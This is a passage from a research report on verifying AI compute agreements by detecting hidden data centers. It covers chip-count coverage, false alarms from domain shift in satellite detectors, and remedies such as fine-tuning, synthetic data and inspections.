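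Most of this capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a lot of chips. Coverage was only 15 percent in November 2025, according to the news site 404 Media, and Epoch AI has since widened its search. The 45 percent figure is a share of capacity, not of sites, so it isn't the recall of a detector. If larger sites are easier to find, the share of sites found would be lower.

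The comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing where the missing buildings are. It works best when the chip total doesn't depend on the sites already found, since an estimate built up from known sites is poor evidence about unknown ones. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from AI computing products by estimated prices. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips up to October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million Nvidia had announced. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI at first estimated 2.5 million chips, partly by scaling up from two data centers it had already located. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million.

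The coverage figure depends on several other assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered, even if they are not yet running, and does not explicitly account for retired chips.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | True coverage of running capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips are in use | Some are in storage or awaiting installation | Higher than 45% |
| Old chips still run | Owners have retired some | Higher than 45% |
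| The six chip designers in the count make almost all AI chips | Others hold 10% of world capacity | About 41% |
| The count includes all of those designers' output | A state conceals some production | Lower than 45% |

Epoch AI thinks designers outside the count probably hold less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but describes its research on some of them as limited and shallow.

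A worldwide count of AI chips is too imprecise to reveal a single hidden site. Epoch AI estimates cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 5 percent error would be 1 million, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far too small to notice.

Counting one country's chips would be more useful to a monitor, but it is harder if the country makes its own. Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei from outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Epoch AI's own estimate is close to the higher figure, partly because the lower one may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

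The choice of production estimate makes a large difference. The Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab sites together hold an estimated 204,000 H100-equivalents, if both use Huawei chips. That would be 29 percent of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, which was about 710,000 by Epoch AI's figures. With the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 and the same mix of chips, the share would be about 65 percent. A monitor using the lower production figure would think it had found most of Huawei's capacity, even if Epoch AI's figures were right and more than two-thirds was still missing.

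Secret production would make the comparison fail when a monitor most needs it. Suppose a monitor estimates that a state has 1 million H100-equivalents and has located 900,000 of them. Coverage seems to be 90 percent, with 100,000 unaccounted for. If the state has also secretly made another 300,000 and put them in a hidden data center, true coverage is only 69 percent. The apparent gap is still 100,000, because both the count and the image search missed the hidden chips.

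Smuggled chips could make a count for China based on Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership too low, even if the world total were exact. Nvidia's sales figures include smuggled chips, so they are part of the world total, but those estimates don't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

### False alarms in an unfamiliar country

The calculations so far assume that reviewers remove every false alarm, but domain shift can also make harmless buildings look suspicious. A detector trained on data from a country where rows of chillers nearly always mean a data center may flag refrigerated warehouses abroad, and reviewers from that country may make the same mistake.

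Let f be the probability that a search of a country with no undeclared site still ends in an accusation. The chance that an accusation is correct is:

P(site | accusation) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With a prior of 20 percent, a model that has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate (f) at home makes accusations that are correct 82 percent of the time. If recall falls to 30 percent abroad and f rises to 30 percent, only 20 percent of accusations are correct. The probability then stays at 20 percent after either an accusation or an empty search, so neither adds information. A government that trusted the home figures would make four wrongful accusations for every correct one. After a few inspections that found only refrigerated warehouses, the accused state would have a good argument for refusing the next.

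## Ways to reduce misses, and what each requires

Nearly all the ways to make a detector miss fewer sites in a new country involve giving it more information about that country or the sites in it. They therefore help least with the kinds of site a monitor knows least about.

### Fine-tuning on local examples

The most direct remedy is to label some examples from the target country and fine-tune the existing detector on them. This usually takes fewer examples than training from scratch because the detector's weights already respond to useful features, such as edges in an image or the arrival of a wave in a recording.

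In *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry-blast discrimination*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from southern California, where labelled data is plentiful. It correctly classified 92.0 percent of single-station recordings, and 97.5 percent of events when they averaged its outputs across stations. They then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of recordings from eastern Kentucky, where its accuracy was 97.35 percent for single stations and 99.46 percent with averaging.

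The fine-tuned network beat one trained on the Kentucky recordings alone, so the Californian examples were still useful about 3,000 km away. The higher scores in Kentucky don't mean that the move improved the network, because the two regions differ in their waveforms and in their proportions of blasts to earthquakes.

*Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* notes that retraining works across regions when the new region has a catalog of events. Seismologists can label quarry blasts because quarries operate openly. Project Maven's models also began to recover in Ukraine once the team could retrain them on pictures of Russian tanks. A monitor with few confirmed data centers in the target country also has to keep some of them for testing. If it has 20, fine-tunes on ten, and the detector finds the other ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, as in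 the earlier calculation. It could instead fine-tune 20 times, each time leaving out a different site and testing on it. A perfect score would then lower the limit to about 14 percent, although this treats 20 slightly different detectors as if they were one.

Fine-tuning can correct for anything the local examples show, including new surroundings, new equipment or a different meaning for the same appearance, but it can't be expected to correct for a design missing from them. It could even make the detector more confident that a building of that design is harmless. In Shaya's tests on radar images of vehicles, better coverage of most types lowered accuracy on the few types with poor coverage.

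### Measurements based on physics

Some measurements, such as the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength, depend more on the process a monitor is looking for than on where it happens.

Kong and colleagues built a two-branch network to use this ratio. One branch took 50 seconds of ground motion from a single station and reduced it to 128 numbers. The other took the P-to-S ratio of the same recording. The final layers combined the two and classified the event as an explosion or an earthquake. The data came from 90 underground chemical explosions and a larger number of earthquakes in four parts of the western United States.

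The researchers first mixed recordings from all four regions and split them at random into training and test sets. They then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each region. The table shows the AUC for regions included in training, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the results for new regions.

| Input to the model | AUC in the training regions | In a new region |
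|---|---|---|
| Ground motion only | 0.99 | Large drop |
| P-to-S ratio only | 0.872 | Small drop |
| Both | 0.99 | Large drop, but the best of the three |

Adding the ratio made almost no difference in regions covered by the training data, so a developer who had tested only there would have left it out. It helped only when the network was tested on a region missing from that data. Kong and colleagues suggest that networks fit their training data very closely, while a physical measurement applies more generally, even if it is less accurate in the training regions. They also warn that a network could learn the location or timing of events instead of the difference between explosions and earthquakes.

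All of these explosions were single charges in the western United States, so moving between regions changed the geology more than the type of explosion. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) covers a case where both changed. A network trained on American explosions and earthquakes was less than 90 percent accurate when applied to the Kiruna mining region in northern Sweden. Applying the network approach to Kiruna's own events gave an accuracy of 90 percent or more, which the P-to-S ratio did not reach.

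The American explosions were single charges near the surface, while the Kiruna miners fired series of charges 800 to 900 m underground, so Rathnayaka and colleagues can't tell whether the geology or the blasting method caused the poor transfer. Their results also show that a physical measurement isn't always a good substitute for local training data.

For data centers, the closest equivalent would be a measurement of power or heat, which doesn't depend on what the building looks like. Dividing by floor area would make buildings of different sizes comparable, much as dividing P by S reduces the effect of an explosion's size. Take two invented buildings of 40,000 m², a data center that draws 100 MW and a refrigerated warehouse that draws 2 MW:

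Data center: 100,000,000 W / 40,000 m² = 2,500 W/m²

Warehouse: 2,000,000 W / 40,000 m² = 50 W/m²

A detector that received this number along with the image could separate the two buildings even if their rows of chillers looked identical.

The power a site actually draws is hard to measure. A thermal image records surface temperatures, but a cooling tower releases much of its heat as water vapor, and a building cooled by a river releases its heat into the water. The size of a substation shows only how much power a site could draw. The monitor would also need the same measurement for every training site.

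Even an accurate estimate of a site's power use would not be enough to identify a hidden computing facility. Steelworks and aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so the detector would need other evidence to rule them out. A state could also put computers inside one of these plants. A 6 MW cluster of 5,000 H100 chips would add only 3 percent to the demand of a plant that already draws 200 MW.

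### Synthetic examples

When real examples are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. The offshore-platform study described earlier did this for clusters of connected platforms, which made up only 271 of its 5,521 training labels. The researchers inserted random arrangements of lines and points, textured to imitate radar echoes, into real radar images of empty sea. They made artificial single platforms and wind turbines the same way, until each of the three classes had about 5,000 examples.

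*Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* reports tests of detectors on 3,960 real platforms in the North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf, none of which had supplied training data.

| Network and training data | False negatives | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, real images | 423 | 1,115 | 89% |
| Larger network, real images | 573 | 657 | 86% |
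| Larger network, real and synthetic images | 437 | 348 | 89% |
| Larger network, synthetic images only | 3,947 | 52 | 0.3% |

For the larger network, synthetic images cut false positives by almost half and misses by about a quarter. The smaller network missed slightly fewer platforms without synthetic images, but it produced three times as many false positives. The clearest benefit of synthetic images was therefore fewer false positives. A monitor could trade some of that improvement for higher recall by lowering the threshold, which was 0.5 in all of these tests.

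Recall for the best detector was 83 percent in the North Sea, 87 percent in the Gulf of Mexico and 93 percent in the Persian Gulf. Some of the missed platforms were smaller than 100 m², about the area of one pixel, so more training examples would probably not have helped much to detect them.

The detector trained only on synthetic images found 13 of the 3,960 platforms. The researchers suspect that it learned features of the artificial textures that real images don't share. This is discouraging for blind spots, where a monitor has no real examples of the design it wants to find. But the evidence is indirect, because the detector had no real images of any platform or turbine. A monitor would have real images of ordinary data centers and would need synthetic ones only for the unusual design. The closest experiment would be to train on real single platforms and synthetic clusters, then test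 on real clusters. The study didn't try that combination; every mixed training set also contained the 271 real clusters.

A small seismic study near North Korea had less success. In *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, Jemberie retrained an existing image network on recordings of events close to the North Korean test site. Explosions were scarce, so the training data included synthetic recordings of shallow events. The network correctly identified 83 percent of events deeper than 5 km and 62 percent of shallower ones. Jemberie assumed that the deeper events were earthquakes and the shallower ones explosions, so some of the labels may be wrong.

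The results include no network trained without the synthetic recordings, so they don't show whether the recordings helped. The class with the added examples was still the harder one to identify. Jemberie concludes that the simulation needs to include how waves scatter in the ground and that training needs more data from real explosions.

Synthetic images also cover only the designs that someone thinks of. A developer could generate images of data centers with enclosed substations or without visible fans, because analysts have already seen both. Intelligence agencies overlooked Iraq's enrichment method before 1991, so they would have had little reason to generate images of a plant that used it.

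### Adaptation without labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation adds unlabelled images from the target country to the labelled training images from home. One common version also trains a second network to distinguish home images from foreign ones, using the features the detector extracts. The detector is trained to classify the labelled home images correctly while making the second network fail. If the features no longer indicate where an image came from, the rules learned at home may also work abroad.

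Kalluri and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on their ground-level photographs from the United States and Asia. For each case, the table compares the best of the eight with a network without adaptation and one trained on labelled images from the target region.

| Task and direction | No adaptation | Best of eight methods | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, US to Asia | 36.3% | 34.7% | 49.6% |
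| Places, Asia to US | 21.0% | 17.8% | 56.4% |
| Objects, US to Asia | 37.0% | 36.7% | 60.4% |
| Objects, Asia to US | 40.4% | 40.3% | 56.4% |

Every method scored below the unadapted network in all four cases. The same methods had given large improvements on an older benchmark where the images differed mainly in style. Kalluri and colleagues think the methods fail here because a change of geography also brings context, design and prevalence shift.

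Differences in how common each category is can cause particular trouble in a search for rare sites. Suppose one-fifth of the home training images show a site, as in the Chinese missile search, while almost none of the unlabelled foreign images do. To make the two sets indistinguishable, training must either give many harmless foreign images the features of sites or discard the features that separate sites from harmless ground.

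The methods in the comparison date from 2022 or earlier, and its images were not from satellites, so newer methods might do better in a satellite search. But even those methods could not correct for concept shift without labels or some further measurement.

Kalluri and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the regions shared 62 categories and each had 138 of its own. The software had to identify the shared categories and label everything else "unknown". The best method labeled 78.7 percent of the unfamiliar images "unknown", but it correctly identified only 38.5 percent of images from the shared categories, compared with 70.7 percent for a network trained on target labels.

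### Flagging unfamiliar images

A detector can also use out-of-distribution detection to flag for users any images unlike its training data. Simple versions flag an image when the network's highest class score is low. Others measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. The detector can then abstain and pass the image to a person.

Abstention reduces misses only if someone examines the images on which the detector abstains. Suppose a country has 100 sites, and the detector finds 49, abstains on 25 and classifies the other 26 as harmless. Recall rises from 49 to 74 percent if reviewers identify all 25, but stays at 49 percent if nobody has time to look. In that case, the monitor at least knows which buildings it has not checked.

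Flagging unfamiliar images one at a time doesn't work very well yet. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on one collection of aerial images. It scored 98.2 percent on new images from that collection and 84.4 percent on UC Merced, the American collection mentioned earlier. They then tried six methods of identifying which of the two collections a single image came from, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.77. When the threshold was set to classify 95 percent of one collection correctly, 83 to 88 percent of the other was misclassified. A monitor with that threshold would either flag most familiar images or miss most unfamiliar ones.

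In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also consider existing methods poorly suited to satellite and aerial images, partly because labelled data is scarce and the scenes are complex. They report better results from a method that combines images with text.

Almansour and Tonguz generally got better results by testing images in batches of 16 to 64. A statistical test compares the whole batch with the training data, so small differences add up. A monitor could use this to learn that a country looks different overall, but probably expected that already. One unusual building in a batch of 64 ordinary ones would barely affect the result.

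Some kinds of unfamiliar image are much easier to flag than others. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, used EuroSAT, the collection of European satellite images, and trained a network on nine of its ten classes at a time. Their method compares the network's internal responses to known images with its responses to a new, unlabelled set. It groups similar responses together, treats groups with few known images as unfamiliar, and trains a small classifier on the result. These are some of its scores when each class was the missing one:

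| Class left out of training | AUC for flagging it |
|---|---|
| Sea or lake | 1.00 |
| Industrial | 0.96 |
| Residential | 0.82 |
| River | 0.81 |
| Highway | 0.56 |

The method flagged open water perfectly but did little better than chance on highways, possibly because at 10 m resolution a highway is a thin line and the rest of the image shows fields and buildings like those in other classes. Giving the classifier the correct labels raised the highway score only to 0.63, so most of the difficulty came from the network's responses.

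The encouraging score for industrial areas comes from a test with no industrial images in the training data, whereas a data-center detector normally has many warehouses and factories among its harmless examples. If a hidden data center looks like an ordinary warehouse, its features lie close to those of the warehouses in the training data, so the detector gives it low scores both as a site and for unfamiliarity. Lowering the unfamiliarity threshold enough to catch it would also flag ordinary warehouses.

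Reviewing the flags could also be a lot of work. One percent of the 19.7 million tiles in the Chinese missile search is 197,000. If grouping reduced them at the same rate as before, about 44,000 candidates would remain. At the novices' pace of 1.2 seconds each, one person would need 15 hours, compared with 42 minutes for the original list. That is still practical for one coastal region, but much less practical for a whole country searched every month.

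Flagging is probably more useful for planning a search. Ekim and colleagues applied their method to a model that maps farm fields, using 1,200 image locations worldwide. The method flagged deserts and polar regions more often than farmland, which made up most of the training data. They calculate that it could screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. A monitoring group could use a map of flagged areas to decide where to collect labels before relying on its detector.

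### Testing on countries and designs left out of training

Before using a detector abroad, a monitor could also test how well it finds sites in countries it wasn't trained on. For each country with enough confirmed sites, the monitor would train the detector on the other countries, then measure and report its recall in the one left out. This requires more training runs but no new data.

Because so few data centers outside the United States are confirmed, a monitor could leave out a company instead. For example, it could remove every Amazon building from the training data and see how many of them the detector finds. This would directly measure recall on one unfamiliar design, a value the earlier calculations had to leave unknown. The result would not apply to every new design, but several such tests would give a range.

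Researchers have begun to build standard tests of this kind for satellite models. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, which compares a model's performance on familiar data with its performance on data from other places, sensors, periods or sources. *RSPDBench* (2026) applies controlled degradations to images. It criticizes many existing benchmarks for changing several factors at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to a particular fault in the images. A monitor needs the first kind of test to estimate performance in the target country and the second to find out what to fix.

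Someone other than the developers should repeat the test. A monitor who had only one version of the poster by Rehem and Arora would not have known that the result for Japan was in doubt. The developers should also not keep adjusting the detector to improve its score on the left-out country, because that country would then no longer be a fair test.

Reports should give recall separately for each region and type of site, along with the number of sites tested. These separate figures would be very uncertain. Dividing 96 data centers evenly among four regions and five types would leave about five in each group, and a detector that found all five could still have a miss rate of 45 percent. In practice, some groups would contain no sites, which would show users where the detector is untested.

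### Declared and inspected sites as training data

An agreement could produce labelled examples. Each state would declare its data centers, and inspectors would confirm what the buildings contain. The monitor could then label archived images of those sites, including ones taken before the roof or the cooling equipment was in place. If states also had to supply power records, the monitor could check its estimates of power and heat against them.

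A state could undermine fine-tuning on declared sites by declaring only unrepresentative ones. Suppose the state in the earlier example declares its 12 conspicuous data centers and hides the other eight. Fine-tuning might raise recall on conspicuous buildings from 90 to 98 percent, which would improve the monitor's test results. But recall on the hidden sites, the only ones the monitor still has to find, could stay at 20 percent.

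A state could use its declared sites to mislead a detector. If it put a distinctive row of generators beside every declared building, a detector trained on those buildings might rely on the generators and miss hidden sites that have none.

The objection applies less to training on declared sites than to estimating recall from them, because the detector can still learn local surroundings, local equipment and the state's ordinary designs from those sites. A state that wants its hidden sites to look different has to develop and build a second design, which may take money and time. Declarations from several states would cover more designs than any one state chose to show. Developers could also check whether the detector depends too heavily on a single feature by covering up that feature in test images.

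Letting inspectors choose some of the buildings they visit would help more, but a random choice from the whole country would rarely find anything. Suppose a country has 5,000 large buildings, four of which are undeclared data centers. If inspectors visit 50 at random, they have about a 4 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four. If they first narrow the list to 200 buildings with large power connections, and all four are on it, the chance rises to 69 percent. The warehouses and factories they inspect would also give the detector reliable examples of harmless buildings. But a state has to agree to such visits in advance, and it may refuse to open military or commercial sites.

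### Local knowledge and searches without a known design

People who know a country's construction and power industries can correct some mistakes before any retraining. An engineer who has worked in China could explain that many substations there are indoors. Someone who knows the food industry could point out which buildings with rows of chillers are cold stores. This knowledge helps especially with concept shift. But local experts may know nothing about a secret design, and those who still live in the country may face pressure from its government.

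A monitor can also search without assuming what a data center looks like. It could list every large building or power connection in the country and try to work out what each is for, using business records, road traffic, thermal images and earlier photographs. Any it can't explain become candidates. Analysts found Syria's reactor building in a similar way, though only after other intelligence had pointed them to the region.

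This kind of search gives an unfamiliar design a chance of being noticed, but it takes many more people and much more information about the country. It works poorly where many ordinary buildings have no public records. It can also miss computers inside a factory whose genuine purpose already explains the building.

The table sets out the requirements and gaps of all these remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves uncovered |
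|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled sites from the target country, with some kept for testing | Designs that none of those sites shows |
| Physics-based measurements | Reliable power or heat data for training sites and candidates | Small sites, and computers inside other heavy power users |
| Synthetic examples | Realistic simulation, and real examples to train alongside | Designs that nobody thought to simulate |
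| Adaptation without labels | Many unlabelled images of the target country | Concept shift and new designs; all eight methods in the GeoNet test lowered accuracy |
| Flagging unfamiliar images | A good measure of unfamiliarity, and people to review the flags | Sites that look like ordinary buildings |
| Testing on left-out countries or designs | Confirmed sites from several countries or companies | Designs unlike any of those tested |
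| Reporting recall by region and type | Enough test sites in each group | Types that nobody has identified |
| Training on declared and inspected sites | Declarations, inspection rights and shared records | Hidden sites that differ from the declared ones |
| Local experts | Independent people who know the country's buildings | Secret designs, and facts the experts can't safely share |
| Searching without a known design | Maps, records and many analysts | Sites inside buildings with a believable purpose |
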